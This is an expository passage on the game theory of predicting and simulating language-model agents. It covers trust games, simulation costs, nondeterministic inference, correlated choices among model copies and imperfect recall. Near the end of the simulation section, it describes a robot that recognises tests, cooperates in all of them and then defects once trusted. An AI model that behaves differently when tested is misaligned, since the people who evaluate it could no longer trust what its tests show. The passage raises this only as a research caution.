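In matching pennies, the modeller's gains from predicting Row better tend to come at Row's expense. In other games, an accurate forecast benefits both players. In the stag hunt that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used, each player gets 4 if both choose Stag, and a player who chooses Stag alone gets nothing. A player who chooses Hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

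Let s be the probability that the counterpart chooses Stag. The modeller expects 4s from Stag and 3 from Hare, so Stag is the better choice only when s is above 0.75. At s = 0.7 the modeller should choose Hare, even though the counterpart usually chooses Stag. The modeller then gets 3, and the counterpart averages 0.9 because it gets nothing when it chooses Stag alone. At s = 0.99 the modeller chooses Stag and expects 3.96, while the counterpart averages 3.99.

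Hedging is also less attractive than in the running game. Moving a weight w from Hare to Stag gains at most w but can lose 3w, so a modeller who can tolerate little loss will mostly choose Hare. The models' behaviour makes Stag reasonable in some settings. At temperature zero and without reasoning, all four models settled on Stag against copies of themselves, and at temperature 0.7 their Nash distances were 0.01 or less. When Llama-3-8B could reason privately first, its average distance rose to 0.54, so a forecast based on its immediate answers wouldn't hold when it reasons first.

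Garcia Segura and colleagues found that shaping can lead agents to the better outcome in their own version of the game. Two naive learners settled on Hare in 90% of runs, and the average reward across all runs was 1.30. With a shaper present, every run settled on Stag and both agents averaged about 3.96. In a game like this, the counterpart has a reason to make its choice easy to predict, for instance by letting the modeller run a copy of it before choosing.

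## Running or inspecting a copy before responding

A modeller with access to the counterpart's model can run it, or study how it works, before choosing a response. This might reveal the probability of each action the counterpart could take, or the action it is about to take. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) call learning the probabilities *mixed-strategy simulation* and learning the action *pure-strategy simulation*. Their results apply to any method of prediction, including reading source code.

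### The odds or the draw

In their examples, Bob sends a robot to play a game for him, and Alice can pay to simulate the robot, but not Bob, before she moves.

Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob's robot, which uses an internal random number generator to play each action with probability 1/3. Learning these probabilities doesn't help Alice, because all three of her actions do equally well against them. But pure-strategy simulation would let her predict the robot's action and win every time.

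Now suppose Bob picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Each action still comes up a third of the time over many games. But the robot Alice faces in any given game plays one action with probability 1, so she can win every time just by learning its odds.

The running game shows the cases in between. Suppose the modeller plays Column and knows that the counterpart plays Top 70% of the time overall. The table gives the modeller's expected payoff in base prizes, before any cost of simulating:

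| How the 70% arises | No simulation | Learns the odds | Learns the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy plays Top with probability 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Half play Top with probability 0.9, half with 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Half always play Top, half play it with probability 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% always play Top, 30% never do | 1.7 | 2 | 2 |

Learning the odds is useful only if it can change the modeller's action. Playing Right is a best response whether the probability is 0.9 or 0.5, so the modeller gains nothing by finding out which it is.

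### What it takes to learn the draw

Hydari and Iqbal describe a language model's output as a sample from a distribution before the state of the random number generator is fixed, and as a deterministic function of that state, the weights, the input, the decoding settings and the numerical environment once all five are fixed. Pure-strategy simulation requires all of them.

A seed sets only the generator's starting state, so the copy must also use the random numbers in the same order as the counterpart. If the copy writes one extra token before its answer, every later token gets a different random number. If the counterpart takes its number from an external randomiser, the sampler's seed doesn't determine the choice, so the modeller can learn the probability of each choice but can't predict which one the counterpart will make.

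### Predicting the action makes trust possible

Whether the difference matters to both players depends on the game. In Kovařík and colleagues' trust game, Alice can lend Bob money to invest. His robot then either cooperates and splits the profit or defects and keeps everything. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, Alice's first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
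| Walk Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts him, so she walks out and both get nothing.

Suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn the robot's action, and then trusts it only if it will cooperate. Bob can't simply cooperate every time in equilibrium, because Alice would then save the fee and trust him blindly, which would tempt him to defect. Let d be the probability that the robot defects. Alice's expected payoffs are:

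Trust blindly: 20(1 − d) − 100d

Simulate: 20(1 − d) − 2

These are equal when d = 0.02. Bob earns 20 by cooperating. If he defects, he earns 100 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates. He is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting when she trusts blindly 20% of the time and simulates the other 80%. In this equilibrium Alice averages 17.6 and Bob 20, so both do much better than by walking away.

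Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, first worked this out for a similar game with a shared profit of 50, a theft worth 150 to Bob and a simulation cost of 7. In that game, the robot defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times out of six. On average, Alice gains 16.25 and Bob gains 25.

They also prove a result for *generalised trust games*, in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could commit to one action in advance. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and the simulator's choice among equally good responses never affects the other player, then allowing simulation creates a new equilibrium that is better for both players than all the old ones.

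Lowering the simulation fee doesn't make Alice simulate more often. Her simulation rate has to keep Bob indifferent, and Bob's payoffs don't include her fee. Halving the fee to 1 halves the robot's defection rate to 1%, while Alice still simulates 80% of the time. The bad equilibrium also remains. If the robot defects at least 90% of the time, Alice's best choice is to walk out without paying to simulate.

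### Why learning only the odds fails here

Now suppose Alice's 2 buys only the probability q that the robot cooperates. If she trusts it, her expected payoff is

20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100

This is at least zero when q is 100/120, or about 83.3%. Bob's expected payoff from a trusted robot is

20q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 80q

so he earns more as q falls, as long as Alice still trusts. A robot that always cooperates earns him 20, and one that cooperates 83.3% of the time earns him 33.3.

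Alice has already spent her fee by the time she decides whether to trust the robot, so the fee doesn't affect her decision. She will trust any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, assuming, as Kovařík and colleagues do, that she breaks ties in Bob's favour. Bob therefore doesn't need to stop at 85%, where her gain from trusting is exactly 2 and covers the fee.

This rules out any equilibrium in which Alice simulates. Suppose she simulates some of the time. Bob never sends a robot with q above 83.3%, because one at exactly 83.3% earns him more whether she simulates or trusts blindly. But at best, Alice breaks even by trusting a robot with q at or below 83.3%, so she can't recover the fee and shouldn't simulate. Without simulation, the game is the original one, where Bob defects against blind trust, so Alice walks out in every equilibrium.

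Bob would prefer to always cooperate and have Alice trust him. He can't reach that outcome, because a slightly less cooperative robot would face no penalty under Alice's simulation. It would face one under pure-strategy simulation, because Bob loses the deal whenever Alice foresees a defection.

### An intermediate level of trust

Learning the odds can help if Alice has an option between full trust and walking out. Suppose she can also choose partial trust, for example by secretly registering the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Partial trust gives each player 10 if the robot cooperates, and gives Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it defects. The robot can't tell partial trust from full trust.

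Alice's expected payoff from partial trust is

10q − 25(1 − q) = 35q − 25

Full trust is at least as good when

120q − 100 ≥ 35q − 25

q ≥ 75/85 ≈ 88.2%

Kovařík and colleagues print this threshold as 88.3% and the earlier one as 83.5%, both slightly too high.

Bob now has a reason not to lower q below 88.2%. At that level, a fully trusted robot earns him 29.4. If q is any lower, an Alice who knows the odds switches to partial trust, and his earnings drop to about 11.8. Lowering q further, to the 71.4% at which she would walk out, raises his earnings only to 14.3. At 88.2%, Alice expects 5.9 from trusting, which is more than her fee.

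In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice mixes between simulating and giving partial trust without looking. Solving for the two mixes at a cost of 2 gives:

- Bob sends the defecting robot 8% of the time. Simulating saves Alice 25 whenever she would have met it, and 0.08 × 25 equals her fee.
- Alice simulates 9 times in 29, or about 31% of the time, which makes Bob's two robots equally profitable.
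- Alice averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

Both do better than by walking away, but worse than the 17.6 and 20 they would get with pure-strategy simulation.

### Which games benefit

The partial-trust result extends to games with many levels of trust if several conditions hold. Bob's robot must have only two actions, and Alice must always be able to walk out for a fixed payoff. Each higher level of trust must raise both players' gains from cooperation, Alice's possible loss, and Bob's reward for defecting. Some lower level must offer Alice a higher ratio of gain to loss than full trust does. In the example, partial trust offers a gain of 10 against a possible loss of 25, a ratio of 0.4, while the ratio for full trust is 0.2. Bob's payoff from being fully trusted and cooperating must also be high enough compared with the other payoffs.

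The negative result also generalises. Suppose the robot sees Alice's action before choosing its own, and never picks a response if another would be better for both players. Then letting Alice learn the robot's odds can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players than all those that exist without simulation. The robot can punish every action except the one Bob wants, and be just generous enough towards that one to keep Alice from leaving. She ends up with no more than she could have guaranteed herself, so she has no reason to give up any payoff to simulate the robot. This is why it matters that the robot can't detect partial trust.

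Simulation can also help when players need to coordinate as well as trust each other. Kovařík and colleagues construct an equilibrium for a case where Alice and Bob have several possible ventures, favour different ones, and Bob does badly enough if Alice walks out after they have agreed on one. Bob usually sends a robot committed to Alice's favourite venture but occasionally sends one committed to his own, which gives Alice a reason to simulate the robot.

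Both players can be better off when one learns less about the other. In an example from the 2023 paper, two partners can start a profitable business, and one of them then protects the money with a four-letter password. If the other partner could predict the password, they would steal the money, so the business would never start. A randomly generated password remains safe from a partner who learns only that all 456,976 combinations are equally likely.

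Pure-strategy simulation can even hurt the player who is able to use it. In another of the 2023 paper's examples, the row player is the simulator:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column does better with L whatever Row does, so Row plays D and gets 2. If Column expects Row to simulate, Column prefers R, because Row will respond with U and Column will get 2 instead of 1. Row then gets only 1, even if simulation is free. In zero-sum games, simulation can't hurt the simulator in this way, but it never benefits the simulated player.

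Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, so no known method for telling these cases apart stays fast as games grow. Their positive results establish only that a better equilibrium exists. When simulation subtracts something from the simulator's payoff and reveals only the odds, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, so the players can still end up in a bad one.

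### Committing to odds

A *Stackelberg game* is one in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows with a small example why committing to odds differs from committing to an action:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Row always does better with U, so Column plays L and each gets 1. If Row can commit to D, Column responds with R and Row gets 2. If Row instead commits to U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51, Column still prefers R and Row averages 2.49. As the odds approach even, Row's average payoff approaches 2.5. Row can average more than 2 only if Column sees the odds but not the result of the draw.

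The same distinction is even sharper in the running game with k = 4. If Column sees that Row has a 49% chance of playing Top, Column plays Left and Row averages 2.47, the figure behind Reny and Robson's point about odds that might leak. Row gets only 1 if Column sees the actual draw. Row should therefore welcome mixed-strategy simulation and resist pure-strategy simulation, whereas in the trust game Bob needs Alice to predict his robot's action.

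A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy can do at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour or the leader can secure the favourable response with a small adjustment. This is because the leader could commit to the equilibrium strategy itself, and the follower's equilibrium actions would still be best responses. The follower has no such guarantee. If Alice saw the robot's odds for free every time, Bob would commit to 83.3%, Alice would trust the robot, and he would earn 33.3 while she earned nothing.

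Simulation differs from this model because Alice decides whether to look, and Bob doesn't know whether she has. Bob could try to remove this difference by paying her to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues doubt this would fully work, since she would be tempted to simulate less thoroughly and keep some of the money.

A leader who chooses the best possible odds also depends on how the follower breaks a tie. At exactly 83.3%, Alice can walk out at no loss to herself, and Bob loses 33.3 if she does. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. It proves that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the optimal commitment is unique, and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

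Moving slightly away from the tie reduces the leader's payoff only slightly. At 85%, Bob still earns 32 from a trusted robot, and Alice now strictly prefers to trust it. But a language model may need a wider margin. Foster's models missed their stated odds by one to three percentage points on average even with a randomiser, so a robot that Bob aims at 83.3% might well fall below it. Alice's estimate of the odds will also contain sampling error, and reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 1,400 independent runs at odds like these.

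### When the copy differs from the counterpart

The theory assumes that simulation gives a correct answer. A copy of a language model may have the same weights as the counterpart but a different input, because the application may add context that the modeller can't see. Even the order in which the actions are listed can matter. Reasoning as Row at k = 2, Gemma 4 always took the first-listed action, so a modeller who ran a copy with the opposite order would predict the wrong action every time and earn 1 base prize, whereas tossing a coin would earn 1.5.

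Hidden sampler settings distort the odds in a similar way. Suppose Bob's robot answers immediately at temperature 1 and cooperates 75% of the time, so its odds of cooperating are 3 to 1. If Alice runs a copy at temperature 0.5, the odds become 9 to 1 and the copy cooperates 90% of the time. She concludes that full trust is worthwhile, and loses 10 on average.

Temperature zero removes the random draw, and with it the need for a seed, but rounding can still make runs differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which one Qwen3 model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match in full less than 8% of the time.

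All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. A copy would have predicted the opening words almost perfectly but the complete text very poorly. An action that the model states immediately is easier to predict with a copy than one that follows long reasoning, unless different lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion.

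The cause was the varying batch size, which an outside modeller can't observe or reproduce. When Thinking Machines used calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the method took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, compared with 26 seconds normally. An operator in Bob's position, who benefits from being predictable, might accept the slowdown.

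Above temperature zero, the rounding differences that Fu and colleagues measured can make even a copy with the right seed diverge from the counterpart. Suppose the random number generator outputs 0.701. The sampler picks Top if rounding leaves Top's probability at 0.702, and Bottom if rounding leaves it at 0.700. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of such a switch, the copy's text will differ from the counterpart's in 63% of thousand-token replies.

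### One run gives one draw

A modeller without the seed can still run a copy, but the copy's action is drawn independently of the counterpart's. Suppose the counterpart plays Top with probability 0.7 on each run. The copy's action then matches the counterpart's with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A Column player who responds to the copy's action as if it were the counterpart's earns 1.58 base prizes on average. Column would do better to ignore the test run and always play Right, which earns 1.7 on average.

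If the prompt determines the choice, following the copy earns 2. A modeller who can't tell whether it does should follow a single run only if the probability that it does is above 2/7, or about 29%. Further runs can show which case applies, since two runs that disagree show that the prompt doesn't determine the choice.

Many runs of the same prompt bring the modeller close to mixed-strategy simulation, because their frequencies estimate the odds. Kovařík and colleagues leave simulation by repeated random samples to future work, but a simple calculation suggests that it can behave differently from learning the odds exactly. Suppose Alice always runs Bob's robot n times, and trusts it only if it cooperates every time. Bob knows this rule, the runs are independent, and the robot behaves the same way in tests as in the real game. His expected payoff is

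qⁿ(100 − 80q)

which is largest at q = 1.25n/(n + 1), up to a maximum of 1:

| Test runs | Bob's best cooperation rate | Alice's average payoff, before costs | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | −15.6 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 0 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Bob can exploit Alice's rule if there is only one test run, but with four he does best by always cooperating. The rule works because a single observed defection ends the deal, so even a small reduction in q, Bob's probability of cooperating, makes Alice less likely to trust him. Under exact mixed-strategy simulation, he could lower q to the threshold without reducing his chance of being trusted.

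The rule also requires Alice to walk away after one bad run, even from a robot she would trust if she knew its odds, such as one that cooperates 95% of the time. The theory of mixed-strategy simulation excludes this behaviour. Bob has to believe that she will walk away and that she won't skip the tests to save money.

All of these calculations assume that the robot Alice tests is the one that plays the game. Kovařík and colleagues warn in the 2023 paper that the other party might supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. An operator may also refuse access to protect privacy or trade secrets. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real encounter, and the researchers expect this to become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable. A robot that recognises tests could cooperate in all of them and then defect when Alice lends the money, so she would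 lose 100 however many tests she had run.

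## Facing several copies of the same model

A modeller may have to predict many copies of one model at once, for example when half the cars on a road take directions from the same assistant. Knowing how often one copy takes an action isn't enough to predict what the group will do, because the copies may choose independently or all make the same choice.

### One rate, different joint outcomes

Suppose two copies each cooperate with probability 0.7. The probability that both cooperate is 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) if they draw independently, but 0.7 if a shared cause makes them choose the same action. This difference can change the modeller's best response. Suppose joining a project lowers the modeller's payoff by 0.6, and raises it by 1 only if both copies cooperate. On average, joining loses 0.11 with independent draws and gains 0.10 with a shared cause.

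Many cases lie in between. If ρ is the correlation between the two choices, then

P(both cooperate) = p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.49 + 0.21ρ

When copies share a prompt but otherwise draw independently, ρ is the share of the variance in their actions that lies between prompts, the same quantity that determined the design effect. If each copy cooperates with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half, ρ is about 0.19 and both copies cooperate with probability 0.53. Seeing one copy cooperate then raises the forecast for the other from 70% to 76%. The forecast would stay at 70% if the draws were independent with known odds, and would rise to 100% if the two actions had a fully shared cause.

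Dependence between copies matters more in large groups. Suppose 100 copies each drive a car and choose between two roads at even odds. If their draws are independent, the number of cars on one road has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25), or 5, so the split is usually between 40/60 and 60/40. If a shared cause fully determines their choices, all 100 take the same road. If every pair of choices has correlation ρ, the standard deviation is 5√(1 + 99ρ), so a correlation of only 0.05 raises it to about 12 cars. At that correlation, the standard deviation of the road's share never falls below about 11 percentage points, however many cars are added.

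### What makes copies choose alike

Two copies with the same weights have the same odds for the same input, but their draws can still be independent. Their choices become correlated when something that affects those odds, such as the prompt wording or the order of the options, varies from case to case but is the same for both copies. A shared random seed can even make their draws identical.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, separated some of these causes. Four separate calls to one model each decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group's loss was the squared gap between the share taking part and a target of one third. Independent draws at the target rate would give an average loss of 0.056. The prompt also contained an identifier, a long random number irrelevant to the task.

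When all four calls received the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash participated at about the same average rate as before. But 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices, and the losses rose to 0.21 and 0.19. The models behaved as if they turned the identifier into a fraction between 0 and 1 and took part when it was below one third, so a shared identifier acted like a single random draw used by all four calls.

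An identical prompt alone didn't produce this result. Without any identifier, Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the expected 33%. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently of each other reduced the correlation, but 61% of Sol's groups were still unanimous under a shared identifier. Giving each call its own random number worked much better, and in all 768 answers the three models tested took part exactly when their number was below one third.

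Copies can also make correlated choices when their prompts differ. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two roads for 60 rounds. Each copy saw its own recent travel times and had its own sensitivity to delay. A road's travel time in minutes was 20 plus 80 times the share of cars on it. Every trip therefore took 60 minutes when the cars split evenly, and the average would be 60.8 minutes if each copy chose independently with equal odds.

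With no traffic report, almost every copy changed roads each morning. Each copy used either road about half the time, as if it were flipping a fair coin, but the crowd moved back and forth and trips averaged 96 minutes in a typical run. In one run, a split of 29 to 21 became 2 to 48 the next day. Telling the copies which road had been less crowded cut the average to 64 minutes. Adding a warning that many other drivers might switch to that road raised it to 95 minutes, and about 96% of the copies stayed on the crowded road. With 47 cars on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road could have cut the trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

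All-human groups stayed close to an even split under the same warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the copies avoided, so with 15 copies and 5 people, the copies averaged 80 minutes and the people averaged 44. The effect's strength depends on the model and its settings. Claude Haiku and Gemini also became less willing to follow the tip after the warning, but neither settled on one road. Neither did GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning on.

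### Measuring dependence with matched and varied prompts

A modeller can measure dependence by comparing two kinds of runs. In matched runs, two copies receive exactly the same text, including identifiers, dates and option order. In varied runs, each copy receives its own prompt variant, drawn at random. The *agreement rate* is the probability that two copies choose the same action. After s Tops in n replies to one prompt, the observed rate is the share of pairs that agree:

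[s(s − 1) + (n − s)(n − s − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

The modeller averages this agreement rate over prompts and compares it with p² + (1 − p)², the rate for independent draws at the pooled share p. At p = 0.7, independent draws agree 58% of the time. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, copies given the same prompt would agree 66% of the time.

Foster's immediate answers as Row at k = 2, with a $100 base prize, imply the following agreement rates:

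| Model | Both copies get the same prompt | Each copy gets its own variant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 | about 78% | 50% |
| Nemotron | about 56% | 50% |

Gemma 4 and Nemotron have similar pooled shares, but a modeller should expect 100 copies of Gemma 4 to all make the same choice on one prompt template, while 100 copies of Nemotron would usually split.

To find the cause, the modeller can start from varied runs and make one feature at a time the same for all copies, such as the option order or an identifier. Repeating the matched runs with a common seed, if the software allows it, shows how much the seed adds. The test copies should run at the same time if the deployed ones will, since a version update or a busy service can affect all of them at once.

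Agreement also depends on the payoffs. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people open-ended questions such as naming a city. Some prompts only asked for an answer, while others offered a reward for matching another participant or for giving a different answer. These are the average agreement rates:

| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
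|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The models adjusted in the right direction, but copies rewarded for differing still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time. Copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Raising the temperature reduced agreement in every condition, which helped when the copies needed to differ and hurt when they needed to match. The data date from November 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

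### Copies as one forgetful player

Game theory can treat many copies as a single player. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that when users run the same program in many places, one instance doesn't know what another has seen or done. Together, the instances can therefore resemble one player with *imperfect recall*, who forgets information it once had. A special case is *absentmindedness*, where a player can't tell apart two decision points on the same path through a game, and so doesn't know whether it has already made the decision. A model called twice with the same prompt and no record of the earlier call is in this position.

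The standard example, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, is a driver on a motorway with two exits. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, use payoffs of 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for driving past both. The driver can't tell the junctions apart, so the same rule applies at each. If she continues with probability c, her expected payoff is

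(1 − c) × 0 + c(1 − c) × 4 + c² × 1 = 4c − 3c²

The expected payoff is largest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so randomising beats both. With perfect recall, a player acting alone never needs to randomise, because she could remember to take the second exit.

The driver has to make a fresh draw at each junction, which is a behaviour strategy. If she uses a mixed strategy, drawing one plan before the trip, she either exits at the first junction or passes both, and no lottery over those plans has an expected payoff above 1. Two copies of a model that share a seed face the same limit. Two copies with separate seeds could get an expected payoff of 4/3, but only if they can mix at the required odds. Models that always take the likelier action would continue at both junctions and get 1.

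In other games, the player needs a single shared draw. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a footballer who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. She can score only if both choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she tosses a fair coin for each choice, the choices match half the time, and she scores on a quarter of her shots against a goalkeeper who dives at random. Always shooting left would score half the time against the same goalkeeper, so the two coin tosses aren't a best response. But a goalkeeper who knows she always shoots left will always dive left.

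This game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies, but it has one in mixed strategies, where a single coin toss before the game settles both of the shooter's choices. Kuhn's theorem doesn't apply to either example because neither the driver nor the footballer has perfect recall. An operator running several copies needs to give each copy its own random number in the driver's problem, but give them all the same one, such as a shared random identifier, in the footballer's problem.

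Treating the copies as one player makes sense only if they share a goal. Two copies that represent opposing clients have the same weights but different payoffs, so game theory treats them as two players. The best plan can also be hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that the expected payoff is a polynomial in the choice probabilities, and that maximising it is NP-hard in general. Bob's payoff from a robot that faces n tests before the real deal, qⁿ(100 − 80q), is a simple example of such a polynomial. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 61 test problems, some of which involve agents tested in simulation. The researchers found that methods based on regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better, consistently beat standard gradient methods at finding strategies that no small change would improve.

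### Deployed populations change

On the population reading, the modeller's 70% can change even if each copy's odds stay the same. In the earlier example, the 70% was the average of two versions with equal traffic, one playing Top 95% of the time and the other 45%. If the provider sends 80% of traffic to the second version, the overall share of Top falls to 55%. Right is still the modeller's best response, but Left becomes better once the second version handles more than 90% of the traffic.

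Operators can also change the odds without changing the model, for instance by adding a randomiser or using a different identifier format. In the group task, Sol's participation rose from about one third to 95% when Ezaki and colleagues replaced random identifiers with ones that begin with the time of creation. Read as fractions, the new identifiers were all close to 1/157, far below the target of one third.

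That fraction grows slowly with the date, so the date alone can change Sol's choice. With a target of 1 in 150, Sol's apparent rule would lead it to take part with an identifier created in September 2026 and stay out with one created in January 2036. The team tested this using identifiers with past, current and future dates, and Sol followed the predicted pattern in all 12 combinations of date and target.

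A modeller can watch for such changes by regularly sending a fixed set of prompts to the model and comparing the results with the log. If the rates on the fixed prompts stay the same while the logged share moves, the mix of traffic has probably changed. If both move, the model or its settings have probably changed. The fixed set has to include realistic identifiers and tools, or it will miss changes like those above.

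### Learning about one copy from another

Foster conjectures that experience against one AI agent could help an opponent exploit other agents that use the same model under comparable prompts and configurations. Wider use of a model would then give opponents more data about its biases and more chances to exploit them. Foster didn't test this. The paper estimates exploitation by learning and scoring on replies to the same prompt, and leaves open whether the biases persist across deployments.

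Some of Foster's results make the conjecture plausible. At k = 8, the reasoning models nearly always played Top whatever the prompt variant, so a modeller who had seen one copy could have predicted most of the others. But Haiku's share of Top fell sharply when it had a randomiser, so data from one configuration may not predict behaviour in another.

Old data can even be misleading if the copies choose based on the order in which the actions are listed, as Gemma 4 did at k = 2, and their prompts list the actions in opposite orders.

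A simple forecast covers all these cases. Let m be the average rate across deployments, pₐ the well-measured rate of one copy, and r the correlation between the rates of pairs of copies like the one observed and the one the modeller is about to face. If rates vary equally in both groups, the best straight-line forecast for the new copy is

m + r(pₐ − m)

With m = 0.5 and pₐ = 0.9, the forecast is 0.9 if r = 1, 0.7 if r = 0.5, 0.5 if r = 0 and 0.1 if r = −1. Collecting more replies from one copy improves the estimate of pₐ but gives no information about r. To estimate r, the modeller needs data from several deployments.

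Learning might also carry over between models. When Ezaki and colleagues compared answers to the same identifiers at targets from one fifth to one third, Sol and the Gemini models agreed in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected if they chose independently. The comparison was exploratory and used specially designed identifiers, and the team didn't test groups that combined different models.

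### When the modeller runs the same model

A modeller built on the counterpart's model has an extra source of evidence, its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose both copies receive the same prompt, and the modeller thinks the counterpart will make the same choice as it does with probability r, whichever choice that is. Its expected payoffs are then:

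Cooperate: 3r

Defect: r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

*Evidential* reasoning treats the modeller's action as evidence about what its copies do, and it favours cooperating when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. *Causal* reasoning holds the counterpart's choice fixed, because the modeller's action can't affect it. Defecting then yields 2 more if the counterpart cooperates and 1 more if it defects, so a causal reasoner defects whatever r is.

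The value of r depends on why the copies agree. If the prompt determines the choice, r is 1 and an evidential reasoner cooperates. If each copy samples its choice independently, with the same unknown probability of cooperating and all probabilities equally likely, r is 2/3, which is too low for an evidential reasoner to cooperate. If the modeller already knows that each copy cooperates with probability 0.7, its own choice is no evidence about another copy's, and defecting has an average payoff of 3.8, compared with 2.1 for cooperating.

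The answer changes again if the modeller chooses its probability of cooperating and assumes that its copy will choose the same one. The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues models evidential reasoning for a forgetful player this way. If both cooperate with probability c, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3c − c², which is largest at c = 1. A modeller that can't tell whether it is choosing an action or a policy for all copies therefore can't use arithmetic alone to decide whether to cooperate.

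The absent-minded driver raises the same problem. Suppose she plans to continue with probability 2/3. She reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so three fifths of her junction visits are to the first. If she reasons causally, she holds her behaviour at the other junction fixed. Exiting then has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing has one of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so she has no reason to change her plan. But if she keeps the three-fifths belief and also assumes that changing her choice at this junction would change it at the other, she will conclude that she should continue only one third of the time. Doing so would lower her average payoff from 4/3 to 1.

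The mistake is to count a two-junction trip twice while also crediting each visit with the choices at both junctions. An evidential driver who counts each trip once keeps to a probability of 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein saw an inconsistency between planning and acting in this example, but Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the two stages involve different considerations and are not inconsistent.

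In experiments, copies of a model often do well when they need to choose the same action and badly when they need to choose different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-shot games after telling them that their counterparts ran the same model. They scored the joint payoffs on a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best possible outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. But when the players had to choose different actions, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst outcome.

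These scores come from probabilities that the models wrote down, so they may not match the choices the models would actually make. The study also doesn't report how the models scored when they weren't told about their counterparts. Ballestero and colleagues varied this information and found that telling a model it faced an identical copy changed what it wrote about the other player but had little effect on agreement on average.

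Two copies that must choose different actions can't do so by reasoning identically from identical prompts. If each independently chooses the first of two actions with probability c, their actions differ with probability 2c(1 − c), which is at most one half. They can do better only if something distinguishes them, such as a number assigned to each copy, with an agreed rule for which action each number takes.

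If a modeller choosing between the two roads runs the same model as the other drivers, its own first inclination is evidence of where most of them will go, so it could do well by taking the other road. This works only if few other copies make the same correction. If every copy does, they all end up on the other road, and each would have done better to choose using its own random number.
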